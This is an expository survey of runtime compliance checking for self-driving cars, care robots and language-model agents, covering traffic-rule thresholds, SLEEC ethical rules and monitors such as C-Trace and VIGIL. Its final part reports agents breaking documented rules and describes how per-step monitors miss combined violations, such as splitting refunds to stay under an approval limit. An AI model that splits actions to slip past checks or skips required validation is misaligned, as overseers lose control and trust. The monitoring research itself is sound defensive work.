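If two motor vehicles collide, the general law of liability applies, but only a "perfect driver" avoids all liability. If a self-driving car hits a child who ran into the road from behind a bus, the owner will very probably have to pay even if the car's trace shows a lawful speed, a safe distance and immediate braking.

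The claim is more plausible if "responsible" means guilty of breaking a traffic rule. Prakken observes that Dutch liability depends largely on whether someone broke a rule and whether harm followed. A proven violation is therefore strong evidence against the driver, although a trace that shows no violation is only a weak defence.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, argue that under English law a highly automated car should meet the standard of a careful human driver, and that its manufacturer may be liable if the car performs worse or has a defect. Drivers owe pedestrians particular care and must anticipate what they might do. An engineer could add "drive as carefully as a reasonable person" to the formal rules, but would then have to define that phrase in measurable terms too.

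Sartor and colleagues encode the UK Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can execute, and run them in a small simulation with three roads and two junctions. Monitors record only potential violations. Separate programs called validators then determine whether each one is punishable, taking exceptions into account.

The Highway Code distinguishes rules with "MUST", which restate legal duties, from advice about what a good driver should do. A monitor that treated the advice as law would report offences that do not exist, but one that ignored it would miss much of what a court considers in deciding whether a driver was careful.

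### Taking the threshold from what drivers do

In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Yu, Zhao and colleagues derive thresholds from recorded traffic instead of physics. They argue that safety formulas are too conservative for issuing penalties, since drivers will not accept verdicts that make nearly everyone an offender. Their data are about five hours of aerial recordings from four Chinese highways and sixteen hours from four city junctions, with some 85,000 trajectories in all.

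Yu and colleagues apply two principles to vague terms. A manoeuvre should not risk a crash, and it should not make another vehicle change its behaviour. Chinese law forbids driving "on the dividing line", for example, but every lane change involves crossing it. Yu and colleagues set the limit for a crossing at six seconds because 99% of crossings in the highway data took no longer than that.

The word "impede" was harder to turn into a measurable condition. A driver changing lanes must not impede vehicles already in the new lane, so Yu and colleagues checked whether the vehicle behind braked at more than 0.7 m/s² or swerved out of its usual position. They found clear interference in 33 of 767 usable lane changes. They then fitted a line that gives the minimum gap for each difference in speed. A car changing lanes at the same speed as the one behind it needs a gap of 13.6 metres, and one that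 is about 11 m/s slower needs 50 metres.

No line separates the two groups well, because some drivers brake early for a car that is far away and others do not brake for one that is very close. Whether a manoeuvre "impeded" someone therefore depends partly on the other driver's temperament. The line that Yu and colleagues chose wrongly flagged 160 lane changes, a false-positive rate they put at 24%, and missed 8 violations. That choice is surprising because the system is meant for law enforcement, where they say wrongful accusations are the worse error. For left turns across oncoming traffic, they set the line at a time difference of 3.4 seconds, which wrongly flagged 9 turns and missed 42 violations.

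The next table shows what the monitor found when they applied it to the recordings.

| Rule | Cases monitored | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Keep within the highway's speed range | 18,953 | 95.06% |
| Stay at least 50 m behind the vehicle in front | 18,261 | 84.46% |
| Leave enough distance to the vehicle behind when changing lanes | 3,729 | 18.88% |
| Do not drive on the lane line for over 6 seconds | 4,181 | 4.04% |
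| Do not interfere with oncoming traffic when turning left | 5,467 | 1.85% |

The two rules with the most violations are the ones for which the law gives exact numbers. Traffic was congested, so most vehicles could not reach the minimum speed, which is 100 km/h in some lanes, or leave 50 metres free. An exact number makes a rule easy to check but does not ensure a sensible verdict. German law also forbids driving so slowly that it impedes traffic, unless the driver has a "good reason". A monitor for that rule would need a definition of a good reason, but it could excuse a driver in a traffic jam.

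One vehicle in the data violated the Chinese 50-metre rule by travelling 19.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead at 55.5 km/h. If both vehicles had the same speed and brakes, the German formula with a one-second reaction time would require 15.4 metres, so the vehicle would have satisfied it.

The low figure for driving on the lane line also needs care, because Yu and colleagues chose the six-second limit so that almost all lane changes in this same dataset would pass. The figure therefore cannot show that Chinese drivers respect the law. A threshold based on common behaviour excuses whatever most drivers do, even if nearly all of them follow too closely. Yu and colleagues propose that government agencies and other interested parties settle the final thresholds together. That seems right, because the data can show what drivers do but not how much of it the law should tolerate.

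The monitor was also installed in a self-driving truck and tested on three violations staged on a test road. It detected all three, with a computation time of about 1.3 milliseconds. In one case, it flagged the truck for following too closely as soon as the gap shrank to 50 metres. The test shows that the monitor is fast enough for live use, but three staged cases can't show how often it would be wrong in ordinary traffic.

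### Exceptions, fault and rules that conflict

Esterle and colleagues tried to formalise a set of rules for German dual carriageways. They split each rule into a condition and a requirement, then wrote every exception into the condition. The duty to keep right, for example, lapses in dense traffic, but they found no official figure for "dense" that an autonomous vehicle could use. Overtaking requires a "substantially higher" speed, so they took a difference of 10 km/h from court rulings about trucks and applied it to cars. When they ran their rules on a public dataset of recorded traffic, they found errors in their definitions, which is a good reason to test any measurable definition of a legal term on real recordings.

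The analysis also exposed a conflict in the German code. Traffic on the main carriageway has the right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let cars from the ending lane merge alternately. The code does not make the second rule an exception to the first. A driver who is refused entry may not force their way in, and if there is an accident, courts often divide the blame. A monitor that returns only "violated" or "fulfilled" for each car cannot express divided blame.

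*Traffic rule formalization for autonomous vehicle* uses defeasible deontic logic to formalize an overtaking rule from Queensland, Australia. The logic is meant to handle both exceptions and vague terms. It suits the exceptions, but the vague terms still need definitions from outside the logic, as Prakken's analysis implies.

Some exceptions depend on who created the situation. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the safe-distance rule that gives a car a set time to restore the gap after another car cuts in front of it. If two cars are ten metres apart, a single frame of the recording looks the same whether the rear car drove up too close or the front car cut in, so the evaluator also needs the preceding seconds.

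In another of their examples, a car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a "no overtaking" sign. By the time it reaches the sign, it may have no room to return to the right lane. The violation appears in the trace at the sign, but the mistake was to start or continue overtaking when the sign was already in view. Huang and colleagues train a planner to anticipate such violations and test it on recorded German highway traffic. An evaluator can apply the same idea in reverse by looking for the last moment when the car could still have complied.

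If a car can't satisfy all the rules at once, many researchers rank them. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025), a survey, describes "rulebooks" that put avoiding a collision above staying in lane. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a broken-down vehicle blocks a lane, and the car behind it must either cross the lane boundary or stop making progress. The paper's planner compares possible routes by the most important rule first and considers a lower rule only if the routes tie on all the higher ones. It also measures how far and for how long each route breaks a rule.

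An evaluator could use the same ranking to check whether the car chose the least serious violation available. The verdict would then depend on the ranking as well as the thresholds. The Dutch code supplies part of such a ranking, but engineers have to fill in the rest, and a court may disagree with their choices.

### Letting a language model translate the law

Writing rules by hand is slow, and someone must revise them whenever the law changes. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a language model to derive requirements directly from Chinese traffic law. They divide the law into 310 provisions and describe road situations with 227 labels, such as "T-intersection". The model learns which labels each provision applies to. A program then retrieves the provisions whose conditions all hold in a given situation, and the model turns them into lists of what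 a car must and must not do.

Finding the right provisions was a large part of the difficulty. Without special training, the small model Qwen3-8B matched provisions to too many situations. For example, it often treated any provision about traffic lights as concerning junctions or crossings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human labels, the model without special training scored 0.30, the best competing method 0.51 and the new method 0.80.

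Jian and colleagues then tested the derived requirements on 896 combinations of road features from a Chinese dataset. The new method scored 0.73 for what a car must do and 0.77 for what it must not do, while the best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39. These scores measure how much the wording overlaps with requirements that people wrote, not how often a car that followed the output would break the law. The untrained model did badly on these situations even though it did well on questions in the style of a driving-licence exam.

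The method mostly automates codification. A requirement such as "yield to pedestrians" still doesn't specify how close to a pedestrian a car may pass before it has failed to yield, and a monitor needs that distance. A language model could propose one, but the choice would need the same justification as an engineer's.

Jian and colleagues also built a monitor and used it at a national competition in China with 20 autonomous driving systems. The cars drove on real roads while software added virtual traffic around them. More than half failed to yield properly to others with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at crossings, and 85% made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings. Experts confirmed the monitor's results. The organisers had designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these percentages are not rates for everyday driving. The lane-marking figure also combines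 crossing a double solid line, which is an immediate violation, with "sustained" driving on a dashed line, which counts as a violation only after a number of seconds that someone has to choose.

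## Turning ethical principles into rules that can be checked

An engineer who wants a care robot to respect its user's autonomy usually has no statute to start from and no court rulings to consult, unlike an engineer who formalises a traffic rule. The people who build and use the robot have to write the rules themselves, so an evaluator has to judge how well the rules fit the principle as well as whether the robot followed them.

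The best-known method for writing checkable rules is SLEEC, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it covers. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, explain it with the example of a robot that helps people get dressed at home. The robot has cameras and voice recognition and can open and close the curtains, and its user wears a smart watch that monitors their health.

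### From a principle to a rule with exceptions

A group that includes users, carers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists works through five stages:

1. **Choose the principles.** The group starts from W. D. Ross's seven basic duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm, and adds others from law and professional ethics, such as autonomy and privacy. It does not rank them.
2. **Find proxies.** A proxy is something concrete that stands in for a principle. Following instructions is a proxy for autonomy, and the robot can do so because it has voice recognition. This gives a first rule: when the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot opens them.
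3. **Look for concerns.** Someone outside might see the user undressed.
4. **Resolve conflicts.** Autonomy favours opening the curtains and privacy favours keeping them closed. The group decides that privacy matters more here and adds an exception for an undressed user.
5. **Check the new rule.** A refusal might upset the user badly, so the group adds a second exception.

The finished rule is:

```
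when the user asks for the curtains to be opened, open them
  unless the user is undressed: keep them closed and explain why
    unless the user is highly distressed: open them
```

The group repeats the last three stages until another round seems unlikely to improve the rule. It also notes how each exception affects the principles. Townsend and colleagues rate the second exception as good for autonomy and psychological health but bad for privacy. A robot that opens the curtains for a distressed, undressed user fulfils the rule by giving up some of the user's privacy, so fulfilling the rule does not mean that the robot respected every principle behind it.

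### What the trace has to contain

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal language for these rules. A rule has the basic form "when *trigger* then *response*", with optional conditions, time limits and "unless" clauses. Triggers and responses are *events*, which happen at an instant, such as a request, or a command to the curtains. Conditions use *measures*, values the robot can read at any time, such as whether the user is dressed.

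To judge whether the robot followed the curtains rule, an evaluator needs the request, both measures at the time it was made, and what the robot then did and said.

| Dressed? | Highly distressed? | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes, no or not recorded | open the curtains |
| no | no | keep them closed and explain |
| no | yes | open the curtains |
| no | not recorded | unknown |

A rule that a robot must open the curtains needs a deadline, such as "within 2 minutes", before a monitor can report that the robot failed to open them. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes of finding its user on the floor. In one design, the robot finished fetching ingredients before calling. Verification software found that five one-minute clock ticks could then pass between the fall and the call, which violates the rule.

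Measures can also go out of date. Consent may last for weeks, but distress can change in a minute, so engineers have to decide how often the robot should update each measure. Each recorded value is also only the robot's estimate. If the robot mistakes a towel for a dress, the log will show that it followed the rule even though it exposed an undressed user.

### The trouble with "unless"

In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) argue that a robot told only to "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not break the rule by opening them for an undressed user, though many people would call that a violation. Similarly, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" leaves open whether she might attend remotely from Rome. They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "p unless q" as "if not q, then p", which is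 equivalent to "p or q, or both". On this reading, "unless" alone removes a duty without forbidding anything. An author who wants to forbid opening the curtains for an undressed user has to add what the robot must do instead.

Let a stand for "the user asks", d for "the user is dressed" and h for "the user is highly distressed". Let o, n and s stand for the obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to say why. The full rule then becomes:

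(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

Working out what a large set of such rules implies is coNP-complete, so it can take a very long time in the worst case. Judging one event is much easier if the log already records which conditions held.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, prefer to avoid "unless" altogether, because a rule with two in a row is ambiguous. An example is "open the curtains unless the user is undressed, unless the user is asleep", where p stands for opening the curtains, q for the user being undressed and r for the user being asleep. If either exception is enough to excuse the robot, the rule means p ∨ q ∨ r. If each "unless" adds a separate requirement, the rule means (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), and the robot is excused only when the user is both undressed and asleep.

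Their replacement is a chain of tests. If the user is dressed, open the curtains; otherwise, if the user is not highly distressed, keep them closed; otherwise, open them. This is clear, but the paper's general template is flawed because it gives the normal response whenever the trigger is present and considers the exceptions only when it is absent. A robot programmed literally from the template would open the curtains whenever anyone asked.

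Longer chains of exceptions can mean different things in different tools. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients with diet and exercise. Under one rule, when a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks what they want. If the exercises have caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

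In De Sanctis and colleagues' program, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply, so a patient who completes every repetition and then feels ill is shown the next exercise. In Calinescu and colleagues' language, any exception that holds displaces the normal response, so a robot following the same wording would call the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose their order to avoid needless interruptions, and they think the robot's basic programming should deal with severe problems. But an evaluator who doesn't know which reading the robot used could easily reach the wrong verdict. The curtains rule would not reveal the difference, because on both readings the robot opens the curtains for a user who is dressed and distressed.

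### Finding conflicts and gaps in the rules

Rules from lawyers, ethicists and engineers can clash in ways that none of them notices. The home-care robot had to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another rule forbade it to call for several minutes after a fall if the user did not agree. If the alarm sounded during the ban, the robot had to break one of the rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. (A robot that puts off the call can still be caught out, if the user falls and refuses help 90 seconds after the alarm.)

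A second check showed that the robot could never call on behalf of an unconscious user, who cannot consent. The revised rule bans calling without consent only if the user is responsive. The robot therefore needs a way to detect whether the user is responsive, and its trace must record the result.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents software that looks for such problems. It detects redundant rules and rules that conflict, either always or in some situations. It also detects sets of rules that stop the robot from doing its job or permit a harm somebody has listed. Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer and a doctor, used an earlier version to write 233 rules, and it found 40 problems in them. They found its reports hard to use because each one gave the value of every measure at every moment.

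The new version shows only the relevant values. In a test with four people, each person was faster with the new version than with the old one, but used them on different cases. When all four worked on the same conflict in the home-care robot's rules, the fastest was using the old version. The test is too small to show how much the new reports help.

These tools originally treated the names of a robot's capabilities as unrelated. They would miss the conflict between "when the battery is low, mute notifications" and "when the battery is low, warn the user", because they had no information that muting notifications prevents the warning. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), Feng, Marsso and colleagues asked a language model to suggest relations between capabilities for nine systems. It proposed 103, and a panel of an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher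 and a psychologist accepted 53. The accepted relations exposed 13 new problems, six of which were conflicts. The panel members were co-authors, though they had not helped to develop the method. Newer models would probably make fewer false suggestions.

The same relations matter when someone reads a trace. For a robot that assesses patients in an emergency department, the panel agreed that "meeting the user" and "meeting the patient" are the same event. Without this information, a monitor could report that a rule about meeting users never came into force, even though the trace contains "meeting the patient".

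Feng and colleagues also compared writing rules with and without the software. A lawyer and a doctor who followed the SLEEC stages without it wrote 57 rules for a dementia-care robot, with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist who also used the software wrote 26 rules for the same robot and resolved all the problems it found. Using the software took at least twice as long. The software can only check for harms that someone has listed, so a clean result does not show that the rules protect the user's autonomy.

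### Degrees of being dressed

"Undressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree. Assadi and Inverardi handle them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. In their example, a dress scores 1, nightwear 0.8, trousers or a skirt 0.5 and a T-shirt 0.4. The user sets the minimum total that counts as dressed, which is 0.8 here. A T-shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so someone wearing both counts as dressed, while someone in one sock and a hat scores 0.23 and does not.

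For distress, the software uses the person's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. A table of rules assigns each combination low distress (0.2), medium (0.5) or high (0.8). Most readings partly fit several rules, so the software takes a weighted average:

D = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Dᵢ is the distress level in rule i, and wᵢ measures how well the readings fit that rule, judged by the condition they fit worst. A score above 0.6 counts as "highly distressed".

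In the worked example the score is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains. If only the medium and high rules apply, that score means the medium rules have 55% of the weight, so the person's readings fit "medium" slightly better than "high". The curtains still open because of where somebody set the threshold.

The robot turns both scores back into a yes or a no, so a user at 0.59 and another at 0.61 get opposite treatment. An evaluator can do better by keeping the scores and sending cases near a threshold to a person. Grading also lets users decide what counts as dressed, which differs between people and cultures. But the engineer still has to draw lines, and now has to justify a number for every garment and a range for every vital sign. Vital signs are also a poor proxy for distress, since a fever or a brisk walk can raise someone's heart rate too.

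### Following the rules and failing the principle

Under the revised rule, the home-care robot may not call the emergency services for one minute if a user falls, stays alert and refuses help. A robot that waits 61 seconds and then calls breaks no rule, but it does little to respect the user's autonomy. The curtains rule has a similar gap. A human carer would probably hand the undressed user a dressing gown and then open the curtains. The robot is built to handle clothes, but it can satisfy the rule without offering the gown. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules about privacy may not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

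De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that their software is effective at enforcing ethical principles because it chose the expected response in all 750 situations they simulated. But they derived the expected responses from the rules, so the test shows only that the software applies the rules correctly. They also classify the robot's state as "ethics-respectful" whenever no rule is triggered, which assumes that the rules are complete.

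Adding more rules may not close the gap, for a reason John McDowell gave in the 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. Words like "respectful" and "cruel" both describe and evaluate an act, and philosophers now say they express thick concepts. McDowell argued that the acts such a word covers may share nothing that anyone could state in non-evaluative terms. For example, speaking softly is respectful beside a sleeping patient but not to one who is hard of hearing. Someone who knew only the physical details of past cases, and did not see the point of calling them respectful, might be unable to classify the next one. This problem goes further than open texture because it arises in everyday cases as well as unforeseen ones.

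Critics reply that people learn the word "respectful" from a limited number of examples, so the examples must have something in common. A defender of McDowell can agree but hold that only someone who cares about respect can see what it is. Either way, an engineer cannot put the pattern into a rule if nobody can write it down. (A language model might learn it from examples, which is one reason to try such models as judges of conduct.)

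Moral particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, object to the rules themselves because they hold that a fact which favours an act in one case may count against it in another. A user's request is normally a reason to open the curtains, but it may be a reason not to if a visitor bullied the user into asking. As Anscombe argued about the grocer, any exception can have exceptions of its own, so no finite list of them can be relied on to be complete.

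Philosophers disagree about whether a principle can include all its exceptions. Townsend and colleagues cite Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who defend principles that take account of all the known exceptions, and John Horty, who doubts that anyone could write a fully qualified rule. Richard Holton suggests ending a principle with a clause that means "and nothing else is relevant". That may keep the principle true, but a monitor can't confirm from a log that nothing relevant is missing.

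People also disagree about which rules are proxies for a principle. One of De Sanctis and colleagues' rules forbids the robot to share a patient's data without consent. Two of the four experts who reviewed it thought it protected autonomy, but a third considered it just a legal requirement, and the team agreed with the third. The robot behaves the same either way, but an audit of its respect for autonomy would include this rule only if the rule is thought to protect autonomy.

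Other disagreements would change what the robot does. Some users would rather be upset than have the neighbours see them undressed, so they would reject the second exception to the curtains rule. Townsend and colleagues think that consulting everyone affected makes a rule legitimate, but they don't expect consultation to settle every conflict.

### How to use imperfect rules

One reply to the particularists is that a rule can be useful before anyone has found all its exceptions, provided that people can keep adding them. Townsend and colleagues intend their rules to be revisable in this way. The hospital from the earlier examples could ask nurses and patients to report occasions when its robot followed the rules but behaved badly, since a monitor would have marked these "fulfilled". The drawback is that somebody has to be treated badly before the rule improves.

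Another reply is to start with cases. The website Machine Ethics describes a method in which researchers collect cases where people generally agree on the right action, identify the duties involved and derive a principle that balances them. Particularists would object to this too, because the result is still a general principle. The method also relies on cases that people agree on, which tend to be the easy ones.

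Evaluators can use cases more directly by comparing the monitor's verdicts with a panel's, as the hospital could do for its door openings. McDowell's argument doesn't rule this out, because the panel members already understand what respect is for. But they would need to know the robot's tone of voice and the user's facial expression to judge whether the robot was respectful, and a log of curtain commands doesn't include these.

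The safest reply is for an evaluator to report only that the robot fulfilled version 3 of the curtains rule, and to treat "the rule protects autonomy" as a separate claim that needs its own evidence, such as interviews with users. Similarly, a violation does not prove that the robot acted wrongly. Under the original ban, a robot would have broken the rule by calling for help for an unconscious user, even though calling was the right thing to do.

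Sometimes no acceptable rule is available, because the people affected cannot agree or the robot cannot detect what the rule depends on. Calinescu and colleagues consider cancelling the robot a proper outcome in such cases.

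## Checking the actions of agents built on language models

A customer-service agent built on a language model acts by sending messages and making tool calls, which are structured commands that ordinary software carries out, such as an instruction to refund an order. The software can log each call exactly, with its arguments and result, so the record of calls does not depend on a sensor that can stick, such as one on a door.

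A language-model agent's trace is still harder to judge than a robot's. A message can itself break a norm, as when the agent repeats somebody's home address or wrongly tells a customer that a ticket is refundable, and either message can be worded in many ways. Tool calls can be ambiguous too. An email tool can send a receipt or an advert, and the log entries for both have the same form.

### Typed events and four data-protection rules

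*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* describes C-Trace, a monitor that Nafiseh Kahani and colleagues built for agents that handle personal data. It checks whether the agents comply with four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its traces contain six kinds of event: user messages, assistant messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasures. The monitor labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains and the purposes it serves.

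The main example is a shopping assistant. Its operator declares three purposes (support, sales and marketing), lists the data each one needs, and assigns every tool to a purpose. Looking up a customer is support, for instance, and needs only an email address and an order number. The four principles then become conditions on labelled events:

- Consent: the agent may use personal data for a purpose only after a consent to that purpose, unless the operator relies on a "legitimate interest", as it does for support.
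- Purpose limitation: every purpose must be one that the operator has declared.
- Data minimisation: a tool call may contain only data that at least one of its purposes needs.
- Erasure: once a person has had their data erased, no later event may disclose who they are.

Written out in full, the consent predicate is:

∀i, ∀c ∈ C(eᵢ), ∀π ∈ Π(eᵢ): processes(eᵢ, c) ∧ π ∉ LegInt → ∃j < i: eⱼ = Consent(·, π, ⊤)

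Here eᵢ is the i-th event, C(eᵢ) is its set of data categories and Π(eᵢ) is its set of purposes. LegInt contains the purposes that rest on a legitimate interest. The dot marks a field that may have any value, and ⊤ means the person agreed. Suppose the ninth event is a marketing email. It uses an email address for marketing, and marketing is not in LegInt, so one of the first eight events must be a consent to marketing. If none is, C-Trace blocks the call.

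The formula has no term for withdrawing consent. If a customer agrees to marketing and later withdraws consent, the first consent is still in the trace, so a further advert satisfies the predicate, even though the GDPR lets people withdraw. The event calculus would avoid this mistake because it can represent a withdrawal as ending the consent. The predicate also doesn't require the consent to come from the person whose data the agent uses. That is harmless in a chat with one customer, but not if the agent works on several people's records at once.

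### Why a claim to have consented is not a consent

Suppose the customer wrote "I already consented to marketing yesterday" just before the marketing email. C-Trace treats this as ordinary text. Only the application's own mechanism, such as an opt-in box or a consent ledger, can create a consent event.

The customer claims to have consented, but the claim may be false. If the monitor accepted it, anyone could switch off the rule by typing one sentence. Under this policy, customers consent by ticking the box, not by saying they consented yesterday. The drawback is that a customer who types "yes, please send me offers" has arguably consented, but C-Trace will still block the email until the application records the consent.

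C-Trace is less strict about erasure, since a clear request in a message is enough to create an erasure event. Both choices protect the customer's data. If the monitor wrongly ignores a consent or wrongly accepts an erasure request, the agent uses less data than it could have.

In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) let people create and cancel permissions by talking to an agent. In their example, Karli forbids the agent to share her medical records, then says that it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The second statement makes an exception to the first, and the exception lapses if she later forbids all sharing again. Karli permits and forbids things by making these statements, so it is reasonable to give them effect, provided that the agent knows it is talking to Karli. The same reasoning does not apply to "I told you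 last week that you could", which reports an earlier permission rather than granting one.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

When the data-category labels were correct, C-Trace caught every violation by four test agents and raised no false alarms. This mainly confirms that the formulas work as intended. A more informative test deleted some labels at random and, separately, added wrong ones. The ranges below cover the four agents.

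| Labels deleted or added | Consent violations missed | Minimisation violations missed | Erasure violations missed | False alarms on harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 5–10% | 2–3% | 0–12% | 0–16% |
| 25% | 12–28% | 8–24% | 12–33% | 0–24% |
| 50% | 37–53% | 20–45% | 16–60% | 0–54% |

The predicates are the same in every row. The errors come from the labelling step, which decides whether a string of characters counts as an email address or a health record and so functions as a counts-as rule. Kahani and colleagues therefore expect C-Trace's reliability to depend more on the labelling than on the policy logic.

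C-Trace missed no violations of purpose limitation at any noise level, but only because the test did not alter the purpose labels. Those labels come from the operator's table of tools and from any purpose stated in the user's request. If the agent adds an advert to a support notification without being asked, the label will still be "support" and the consent rule will not apply.

A separate check points to the same weakness. Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to label 251 of the violations. Its labels matched theirs in at least 99% of the erasure and minimisation cases but only 71% of the consent cases. They attributed the difference to real ambiguity about when using a support channel for another purpose requires consent.

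### Fixed rules compared with a model that reads the trace

An evaluator can also skip typed events and have a language model read the whole trace, as Pitis and colleagues do. Researchers call a model used this way a judge. It can recognise an advert inside a support message however the agent words it. A fixed rule can't do that, but it gives the same verdict every time and identifies the event that broke the rule.

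*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. VIGIL is a monitor for agents that use "skills", packages of instructions and tools whose documentation also contains rules. Conventional software converts the agent's tool calls into typed events. A language model then drafts formal rules from the documentation, using only the actions and values that appear in those events. Finally, conventional software checks the events against the rules.

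In one recorded run, an agent had to find moving objects in a dashcam video. It estimated the camera's motion and used the estimate to compute an outline of everything else that moved. The rules required it to validate the estimate before using it, but it validated only the finished outline. Each call looked harmless, and the outline passed its format check. VIGIL can detect the violation because its rule requires an earlier event that validated the same item.

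The main test used 152 runs, 72 with a violation and 80 without. The comparison included a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, as well as AgentSpec and Progent, which check each action when the agent proposes it. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of violations found.

| Method | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
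| VIGIL | 69 | 8 | 89.6% | 95.8% |
| Model judge | 48 | 5 | 90.6% | 66.7% |
| Progent | 40 | 47 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 | 73.9% | 47.2% |

The judge's alarms were as reliable as VIGIL's, but the judge missed a third of the violations. The two did about equally well on another benchmark, where a single action was usually enough to reveal the violation.

The choice of runs probably favoured fixed rules. Li, Chen and colleagues counted a run as a violation only if they could identify the broken rule and the responsible events in the trace, and they left out unclear cases. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it removes the cases where a reader's judgement would have the biggest advantage over fixed rules.

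The corpus also contains far more violations than most operators would expect. If only 5% of runs broke a rule and VIGIL's error rates stayed the same, about two alarms in three would be false. It did better than that on 216 runs of published skills, where the researchers confirmed 34 of its 44 alarms, though this doesn't show how many violations it missed. In one confirmed case, the documentation told the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date, but the agent carried on after the version check failed. In another, an agent using a tool that detects memory errors ran two testing programs without switching off their memory limits, which can make the tests useless. The documentation tells agents to switch off each program's limit but never states the general rule, which the researchers took from a compiler's manual. They class the case as a gap in the documentation,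 although the agent also failed to follow the instructions for each program.

VIGIL's mistakes again came mostly from the steps before the logic. In one run, the agent called a script that made an archive and deleted the original file without checking the archive. The trace contained only the call to the script, so VIGIL missed the violation. In another, the model that drafted the rules left the word "bulk" out of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar, so VIGIL flagged a single harmless change. Recall fell from 95.8% to 63.9% when the researchers removed the part that identifies each call's arguments.

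Checking each step separately can also miss violations, even if the labels are right. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the policy. For example, an agent could make five refunds that are each below the limit for a manager's approval but together well above it.

Neither a rule nor a judge can make up for facts missing from the trace. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) deals with actions that look normal and that the user asked for, such as sending someone files, but that break the organisation's policy because of who the recipient is. In *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search*, Kong, Yin and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when language models write the rules. Asked for a rule about attendance at a restaurant, a model may write one that relies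 on staff testimony although the restaurant keeps only check-in records. Their method first chooses the trigger and the evidence from the available records, then writes the rule as a sentence.

### What could validate a judge's verdict?

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* simulates agents that fish in a shared lake, advertise products or compete as chatbots. The agents can report one another for breaking norms. A small model, GPT-5 mini, decides which agents really broke them, and the paper calls its verdicts ground truth. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, checked these verdicts by reading the full transcripts, and the two models agreed on 81% to 89% of the agents.

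Raw agreement can be misleading, since two judges who each flag half of all cases at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The paper's counts give a kappa of about 0.75 for the advertising agents and 0.6 for the other two groups.

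The remaining disagreement affects the results. GPT-5.4 flagged 548 of the chatbot agents, and GPT-5 mini cleared 110 of those. If an enforcement system removed one of the 110, the paper would count that as removing a well-behaved agent. The paper concludes that its violation rates are, if anything, too low, but that follows only if GPT-5.4 is right.

Some norms allow a better check. The fishing agents must report honestly, so a program could compare the catch an agent reports with the recorded catch. Researchers could also plant violations in harmless transcripts and count how many the judge finds. For a norm such as "do not post deceptive claims", the obvious check is to compare the judge's verdicts with those of a panel of people, though the evidence on how well such judges agree with people is mixed.

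Judges agree well with people when the question is narrow. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people decided whether a chatbot's response was an instance of one particular violation. Their kappa with the judge was 0.71, close to the 0.76 they reached with each other. *iOSWorld* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, reports a kappa of at least 0.64 between its judge and each of four annotators. When that judge erred, it was too strict about as often as it was too lenient.

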